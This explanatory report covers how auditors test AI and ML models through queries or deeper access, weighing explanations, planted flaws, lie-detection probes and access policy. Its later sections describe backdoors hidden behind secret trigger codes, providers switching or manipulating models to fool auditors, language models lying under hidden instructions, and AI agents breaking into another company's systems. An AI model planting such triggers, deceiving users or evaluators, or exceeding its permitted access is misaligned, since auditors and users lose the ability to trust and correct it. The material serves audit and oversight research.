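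The proof constructs models that an auditor can't tell apart even with two applicants from the same region, or with any group below a certain size. At a tolerance of 1%, she needs at least a dozen applicants from the same region. If there are a million equally common regions, she can expect to find two applicants from the same region after collecting about 1,000 letters, but finding twelve takes well over a million letters.

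### Three spheres

Accurate explanations may need very small regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example with inputs split equally among three concentric spheres in d dimensions. The middle sphere has radius 1, and the radii of the other two differ from it by at most 1/(3584·d²). The model refuses everyone on the middle sphere and approves everyone else. Each explanation applies a linear rule within a ball, so a flat boundary separates approvals from refusals there.

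If the ball is large, most points on the middle sphere have a twin directly above them on the outer sphere, with the opposite decision. A flat boundary passes between a point and its twin only in a narrow band, because the spheres curve away from it. Outside that band, the rule gives both twins the same decision and is wrong about one of them. A small enough ball avoids this problem but contains very few inputs. For an input on the outer sphere, the theorem says that either the local loss is at least 1/6 or the region contains at most

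3^(1 − d)

of all inputs. That is one in 19,683 for ten features and about one in 10⁴⁷ for 100, so λ is at least this small whenever the explanation is accurate.

The published proof, which covers five or more dimensions, uses an inequality about the size of spherical caps in the wrong direction at one step. The conclusion still appears to hold, because a ball that contains more than a fraction 3^(1 − d) of the inputs must cover a cap on one of the spheres that reaches at least about 20° from the cap's center. Over that distance, the spheres curve by far more than the gap between them.

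The spheres are an artificial example, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg didn't measure λ for real explanations. They argue that it must be tiny for images, because a linear rule based on one photograph would be uninformative about almost any other. They are more optimistic about tabular data with few features, especially for *Anchors*, which looks for the largest box in which the decision stays nearly constant.

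### What choosing the inputs would change

If the auditor can choose her inputs, she can draw artificial applicants inside the region and query the model on each, rather than wait for other applicants to fall there. As with the share of refusals near an applicant, she can measure one explanation's local loss to within five percentage points with about 740 queries, however small λ is. Checking 100 explanations takes about 74,000 queries.

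The auditor needs to know which region an explanation covers, and many explanations, such as gradients, don't specify one. She also has to draw realistic inputs from that region, which is easy for a few columns of numbers but much harder for photographs. Even a local loss of zero doesn't make an explanation trustworthy, because the explanation could still be misleading in some other way.

### When explanations save queries

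Explanations can also help an auditor study the model. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) considers whether changing one feature, such as an applicant's gender, can ever change the decision. Without explanations, the auditor can query random pairs of applicants who differ only in gender. If the decision differs for 1% of such pairs, querying about 300 pairs gives a 95% chance of finding one.

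If the model is linear and the bank gives *counterfactual* explanations, one query is enough to tell whether gender affects the model's decisions. A counterfactual is the nearest input with a different decision. For a linear model, the shortest way to the decision boundary changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so the auditor only has to check whether gender changed. If it didn't, its weight is zero and it doesn't affect any decision.

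Even for the same linear model, in the worst case the auditor learns nothing from an anchor beyond what she already knows from the decision. She then has to learn the model's weights, which takes on the order of d·log(1/v) queries, where v is the share of pairs whose decision changes. Typical anchors are more useful. On census data, they more than halved the queries needed to learn the weights to a given accuracy.

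For a decision tree, the bank can reveal the path of yes-or-no tests that led to the decision. The auditor looks for gender on the path and, if it isn't there, changes another feature to explore a different branch. In the worst case, the number of queries grows with the number of nodes in the tree. Yadav and colleagues compared the average number of queries this method needs with the average for random testing on three datasets.

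| Data | Nodes in the tree | Queries using paths | Queries using random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 188 | 11 | 248 |
| Credit default | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |
| Forest cover | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |

Each of these trees used the feature the auditor was looking for, so the table shows how quickly she finds a feature that is there. To establish that a tree never uses gender, she would have to explore the whole tree. Finding a test on gender along a path also doesn't prove that gender matters, because both branches below the test may lead to the same decision.

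These savings depend on the bank giving honest explanations. A bank hiding its use of gender could return a false counterfactual in which gender doesn't change. The auditor can look for a nearer input with a different decision, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. For anchors, Yadav and colleagues conclude that she should ignore the explanations if she suspects the bank of lying. Measuring an anchor's accuracy to within one percentage point takes about 18,400 queries, while the 300 random pairs take 600.

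### Behavior hidden on purpose

Someone who controls the model can also deliberately hide behavior from an auditor. Suppose a model misbehaves only when the input contains a secret 128-bit code. There are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible codes, so an auditor who had tried a billion every second since the beginning of the universe would have covered about a trillionth of them. Yet the misbehavior could be common in use if the people who know the code add it to their inputs.

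Srivastava proves a similar result with a *trapdoor one-way function*, which is infeasible to reverse without a secret key. Each input needs its own matching code, which only someone with the key can work out. Once the model is in use, every input can trigger the unsafe behavior, but no efficient test without the key can distinguish the model from a safe one, except with negligible probability. The auditor must also be unable to compute the function herself, or she could create matching pairs of inputs and codes by running it forward.

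A backdoor triggered by a single secret code would defeat an auditor who can only send queries. Cryptography can also protect the code from people who know more about the model, for example by letting the model recognize the code without storing it in readable form. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed how someone who trains a model could plant a backdoor that no efficient black-box test can detect. Such results rely on standard cryptographic assumptions that nobody has proved.

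A provider that can recognize the auditor may not need cryptography to mislead her. Many of the methods in the earlier sections produce conspicuous queries, such as eleven nearly identical applicants or a hundred copies of a file with random passages missing. The provider could send these to a different model and use its usual model for everyone else. Yadav and colleagues point out that if all the decisions and explanations come from another model, the auditor can't detect this from the answers. She would be measuring the wrong model however many queries she made.

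She can make the switch harder by using ordinary customer accounts and realistic inputs. She can also resubmit real customers' past applications and compare the decisions. A mismatch would be evidence of a switch, although with a language model she would first have to rule out random variation. Matching decisions wouldn't prove that there was no switch, because the provider could have stored its earlier answers. As a solution, Yadav and colleagues suggest that the provider give the model to a trusted third party, which would answer the auditor's queries.

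## What have query-only audits found, and what does more access buy?

A fault that affects many people is much easier to find than a secret trigger, and queries alone may be enough. Liu and Yang (2026) tested this in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* by planting flaws in medical models and asking a language model to find them from the models' predictions alone.

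The data came from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries. Liu and Yang trained eight models on 25 facts about each patient, such as age, blood pressure and drowsiness. Half predicted death within six months, and half predicted death or dependency at six months. For each outcome, there was a logistic regression, a neural network and two models built from decision trees. Liu and Yang made three flawed copies of each model. One copy predicted too low a risk for a subgroup, such as women with a particular loss of vision. Another reversed the effect of a known risk factor, such as drowsiness, so that it appeared to lower the risk. The third had a sudden step, such as a jump in risk above the age of 69. The subgroup and step flaws changed the log-odds by 1, enough to turn a predicted risk of 20% into 40% or 8%.

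The auditor, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could write code that sent artificial patients to each model and returned the log-odds, but it could not see the weights. It audited each of the 32 models three times without knowing which ones had planted flaws. It found the flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on flawed models, and listed it first in 68 of those. All three misses were on one model, where the planted flaw reversed the weakest of the chosen risk factors. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the 95% confidence interval for the success rate, 80% to 99%, is based on 24 flawed models rather than 72 independent tests.

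GPT-6 Astra also wrote a surrogate for each model, with a mean R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for a standard surrogate of the kind an analyst might fit. Its surrogates were much longer, with a median of 128 terms instead of 42, so they are easier to test than to read. Access to the weights barely helped, raising the mean R² for two neural networks from 0.947 to 0.951. Liu and Yang's *Computation, not weight access* (2026) had reached a similar conclusion. In that study, language models with a calculation tool audited simulated networks of up to 38,401 weights equally well with or without access to the weights.

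The main weakness was false alarms. GPT-6 Astra reported 1,132 problems. A program could check 1,089 of them by querying the model, and 60% of those failed the check. For steps and subgroups, passing required an average effect of at least 0.25 in log-odds. Most of the failed reports described a real but smaller effect, usually a minor step in a tree-based model, whose output moves in steps by design. Others were true only for some patients. The program could not find the remaining 164 problems, 15% of those it checked, in the model. GPT-6 Astra also reported more problems in clean models than in flawed ones, with averages of 17 and 10, so a long list does not indicate a serious flaw. Such an auditor is most useful if a program tests each report with further queries before anyone reads it.

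Liu and Yang wrote a script that found all 24 flaws, and none of its reports failed the check. But they knew which kinds of flaw to look for when they wrote it, and they gave it a list of established risk factors. GPT-6 Astra had no such list, although its prompt described the three kinds of problem. The test therefore doesn't show how well either the script or GPT-6 Astra would find an unexpected kind of flaw.

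An accurate audit can still report relationships that don't hold in patients, because much of what a flexible model contains is noise. In the clean models, GPT-6 Astra listed 601 relationships that doctors would not expect. Only 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs.

### Why 25 inputs were not too many

Liu and Yang report a median of 12 tool calls per run, but not the number of model queries. We can't infer that number from the tool calls, because a single call could query the model about a long list of patients. We can still estimate how many queries a search for such flaws would take.

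With only two settings for each of the 25 inputs, there are about 33.6 million possible patients. But each subgroup flaw depended on just two or three conditions. An auditor could start with a patient who meets none of them, for example a 50-year-old with normal blood pressure and no deficits, and then change every set of one, two or three inputs. This takes

1 + 25 + 300 + 2,300 = 2,626

queries. A subgroup flaw then adds −1 to one of the Möbius terms, which stands out if the model's own interactions are small. The other flaws take even fewer queries. Switching a risk factor on and off for one patient can reveal that its effect is reversed, and raising a patient's age from 40 to 90 one year at a time takes 51 queries and reveals any step.

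The flaws also covered many patients. All but one changed predictions for 6% to 96% of the training patients, and the other changed them for 1%. By the formula ln(20)/v, about 50 random patients have a 95% chance of including someone from a group that makes up 6% of patients, and a 1% group takes about 300. The tool also returned unrounded log-odds, so a single pair of queries could reveal a step as small as 0.15. A search like this would have missed a flaw that required fifteen particular inputs or a secret code.

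### What access adds, task by task

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) varied together how much of the model the auditor could see, how many queries it had, and how much computing power it could use to analyze the results. The auditor was a small neural network, called a *probe*, that they trained on examples with known answers. They used its number of parameters as the measure of computing power.

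Its first task was to estimate a *fairness gap*, the difference between two groups' approval rates, for small classifiers with five inputs. The probe had between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. Using more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest probes. Using larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, while access to the raw score and hidden layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

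This is expected, because the gap depends only on the model's outputs. If an auditor queries the model on n/2 people from each group and compares the approval rates, the standard error is at most 1/√n, whether or not the auditor can see the hidden layers. That limit is ten percentage points for 100 queries and one point for 10,000.

The second task was to detect manipulated answers, where a dishonest developer receives a query about one person but returns the model's output for a similar person who got the opposite decision. Goyal and colleagues measured success by *AUROC*, the probability that the probe scores a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

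On this task, more queries could not replace access at all. When the probe was given only the models' decisions, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50 whether it had one query per model or 1,400, and regardless of the probe's size. Averaged over all these query counts and probe sizes, the raw score added 0.08 to the AUROC, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing.

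The 1,400 queries went to the models used for training, and the probe then judged each answer from an unfamiliar model separately. Goyal and colleagues point out that the probe would have to learn the model under audit to recognize a false decision. The experiment did not test an auditor who collects many answers from that model and looks for inconsistencies between them.

In the third task, the probe had to detect lies among replies from four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. For most of the lies, the model had a hidden instruction to deceive the user about a simple fact. The table gives the average AUROC over the four models for the largest probe. A transcript is one question with its reply, and each row includes the information in the rows above it.

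| What the probe sees | 100 transcripts | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Token probabilities | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Six hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

These figures show roughly how many transcripts each kind of access can replace. Token probabilities cut the number needed by about a factor of three, since 1,000 transcripts with them worked slightly better than 3,000 with the reply text alone. One hidden layer cut it by more than a factor of thirty, since 100 transcripts with one layer beat 3,000 without any. Adding the other five layers cut it by about a factor of five, since 560 transcripts with all six matched 3,000 with one. More computing power helped much less, since a probe 25 times as large improved the AUROC by at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts.

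However, the number of transcripts needed to make up for not seeing a hidden layer differs between models. For Mistral, 1,000 transcripts with token probabilities were as good as 100 with a hidden layer. For Qwen, 3,000 transcripts with token probabilities gave only 0.88, compared with 0.98 for 100 with a hidden layer. A rule for how much access is needed, based on tests of one model, could therefore be wrong for another.

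More access also didn't help much with unfamiliar lies. Goyal and colleagues tested the trained probes on other kinds of deception, such as a model denying that it knows the answer to a dangerous question. With every layer and 3,000 transcripts, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on unfamiliar ones. When a model lied by choosing the wrong letter in a multiple-choice question, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. Beyond about 560 transcripts, more training data made the probes that read hidden layers worse at detecting unfamiliar lies, probably because they overfit to the lies in their training data.

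### Asking better questions

An outside auditor can choose which questions to ask, an option Goyal and colleagues' probes lacked, and this sometimes makes up for not seeing the model's internals. In *Predicting the Performance of Black-Box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025) asked models follow-up questions and used the probabilities of the responses to train a linear predictor of whether the original answers were correct. It was sometimes more accurate than linear predictors that read the model's activations. The same method could distinguish a normal model from one with hidden instructions to give wrong answers or put bugs in code. It could also tell different models apart, which would help an auditor who suspects that a provider has substituted another model.

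Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026), in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, worked out how the choice of questions affects how many an auditor needs. They assume the auditor has a collection of models and knows which have a certain property, such as training on sensitive data. She sends the same questions to all of them and to a new model, then uses the differences between the responses to decide whether the new model has the property.

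Their *discriminative factorization* writes the squared difference between two models' responses to a question q as

α₁(q)·φ₁ + α₂(q)·φ₂ + … + α_r(q)·φ_r.

Each φ measures how much the two models differ in one respect, and the matching α measures how well the question reveals that difference. A question about football has an α near zero for political training data. Suppose that, for each of the r respects, at most a share ρ of the possible questions have an α of exactly zero. If the auditor has enough labeled models, the probability that n random questions leave her unable to do better than guessing is at most

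r·ρⁿ.

For one respect and ρ = 70%, nine questions reduce this probability to about 4%. For five respects, getting below 4% takes 14 questions. The reasoning is the same as for random queries that miss part of a neighborhood, except that an uninformative question now counts as a miss.

An auditor can use the labeled models to estimate which questions are informative, because informative questions produce large differences among those models. Helm and colleagues tried this on models fine-tuned with or without political texts, models with or without a hidden instruction to favor "natural" remedies, and systems with or without access to restricted company documents. In all three cases, the questions their method selected led to fewer errors than random ones. For the restricted documents, ten selected questions brought the error close to zero, while the error stayed above 10% with about 20 questions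 that the method had rated uninformative.

The selection was far from perfect, and questions Helm and colleagues knew to be informative worked better still. The larger obstacle is getting the labeled models. In one simulation with ten respects, 100 labeled models were too few for any number of questions to help. Each of the three real tests used variants of a single base model, which an auditor of a closed commercial model may not be able to create.

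### Letting the owner do most of the work

Some audits are expensive because people have to judge the outputs. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows how an auditor can leave most of this work to the model's owner without trusting the owner.

Suppose a provider claims that its model gives an unacceptable answer to 10% of inputs, but the true share is 12%. An auditor working alone would have to evaluate about 2,600 answers to tell these two rates apart with 95% confidence either way. Instead, she draws 10,000 inputs and asks the provider for a verdict on each answer. About 1,200 of the answers are unacceptable, so the provider has to misreport about 200 of them to support its claim. The auditor then picks some of the inputs at random, queries the model and judges the answers herself. Each check has a 2% chance of exposing a false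 verdict, so 150 checks expose at least one with 95% probability. She needs somewhat more than 150 because the sample could contain fewer unacceptable answers by chance.

Let g be the gap between the largest error the auditor should accept in a claim and the smallest error she must catch. Working alone, she needs on the order of 1/g² evaluations. If the model's owner helps, the owner makes about 1/g² evaluations and she makes about 1/g, so halving g doubles her evaluations instead of quadrupling them. Couteau and colleagues prove that no such procedure can improve on these rates. Their own version requires the same number of evaluations from each side as this simple spot check, but can require the two sides to exchange less data.

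The method works for any claim about an average, including accuracy, the rate of harmful answers and differences between groups. It saves little on a claim that the model never fails, because about 3/g queries with no failures are already enough to bound the failure rate at g. The two sides may disagree about what counts as harmful. The procedure still works if g is more than twice their average disagreement, so if they differ on 0.5% of answers, it can only detect errors of more than one percentage point.

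The number of inputs an auditor needs also depends on where they come from. If they have to come from real users, she must collect about 1/g² of them, although she judges only 1/g. If a public program generates them, she needs only about 1/g inputs. The provider can settle on a model first and then use a lottery draw to choose the program's random seed, so that nobody can prepare for the test. The provider evaluates the resulting inputs once, and any number of auditors can check the results. However, the guarantee then applies to artificial inputs, which may differ from what real users send. It also depends on the model staying the same, so a provider could still cheat by switching models during the audit.

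### The dispute over auditors' access

In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits. With weights and gradients, an auditor can run stronger attacks and study how the model works. Documents about the model's training can help her decide where to look. Some other researchers treat black-box access as the minimum an auditor needs, and others argue that the right level of access depends on the question.

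The experiments above mostly support the last view. Queries were enough to find simple flaws in the stroke models and fairness gaps, but manipulated answers and lies were much easier to detect with more access. Goyal and colleagues also mention a 2025 exercise in which researchers gave a language model a hidden objective. A team with the weights and training data discovered the objective, but a team limited to queries did not.

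Developers object that deeper access could expose trade secrets and private information. Ordinary queries carry some of the same risks, since outsiders have already used them to infer details of a model's design, extract training data and train competing models. Goyal and colleagues suggest that developers and auditors could negotiate, and that a developer that refuses to show its model's internals could offer more queries or computing power instead. Their manipulation test shows that this would not work for every audit.

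Evaluators can also work inside the company, with much more access but less independence. Even then, their access can be limited. In 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the company after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers could address only seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They also could not query the main model involved, so in that respect they had less access than an ordinary black-box auditor.

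Current laws give outside auditors few general rights to examine a model. New York City requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools, but these audits compare selection rates between groups, which doesn't require access to a model's internals. The EU's Digital Services Act gives auditors of the largest online platforms access to relevant data and premises. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and can appoint independent experts to evaluate it. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain safety incidents, but its definition of these incidents is too narrow to cover the Hugging Face break-in.

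At the US federal level, outside audits of these models depend mainly on voluntary promises. In September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the government was considering making the accord legally binding.

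The accord originally had no deadlines. In December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls in place by the end of January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the dated commitments Stan lists specifies whether the auditors will see a model's weights and activations or only its answers.
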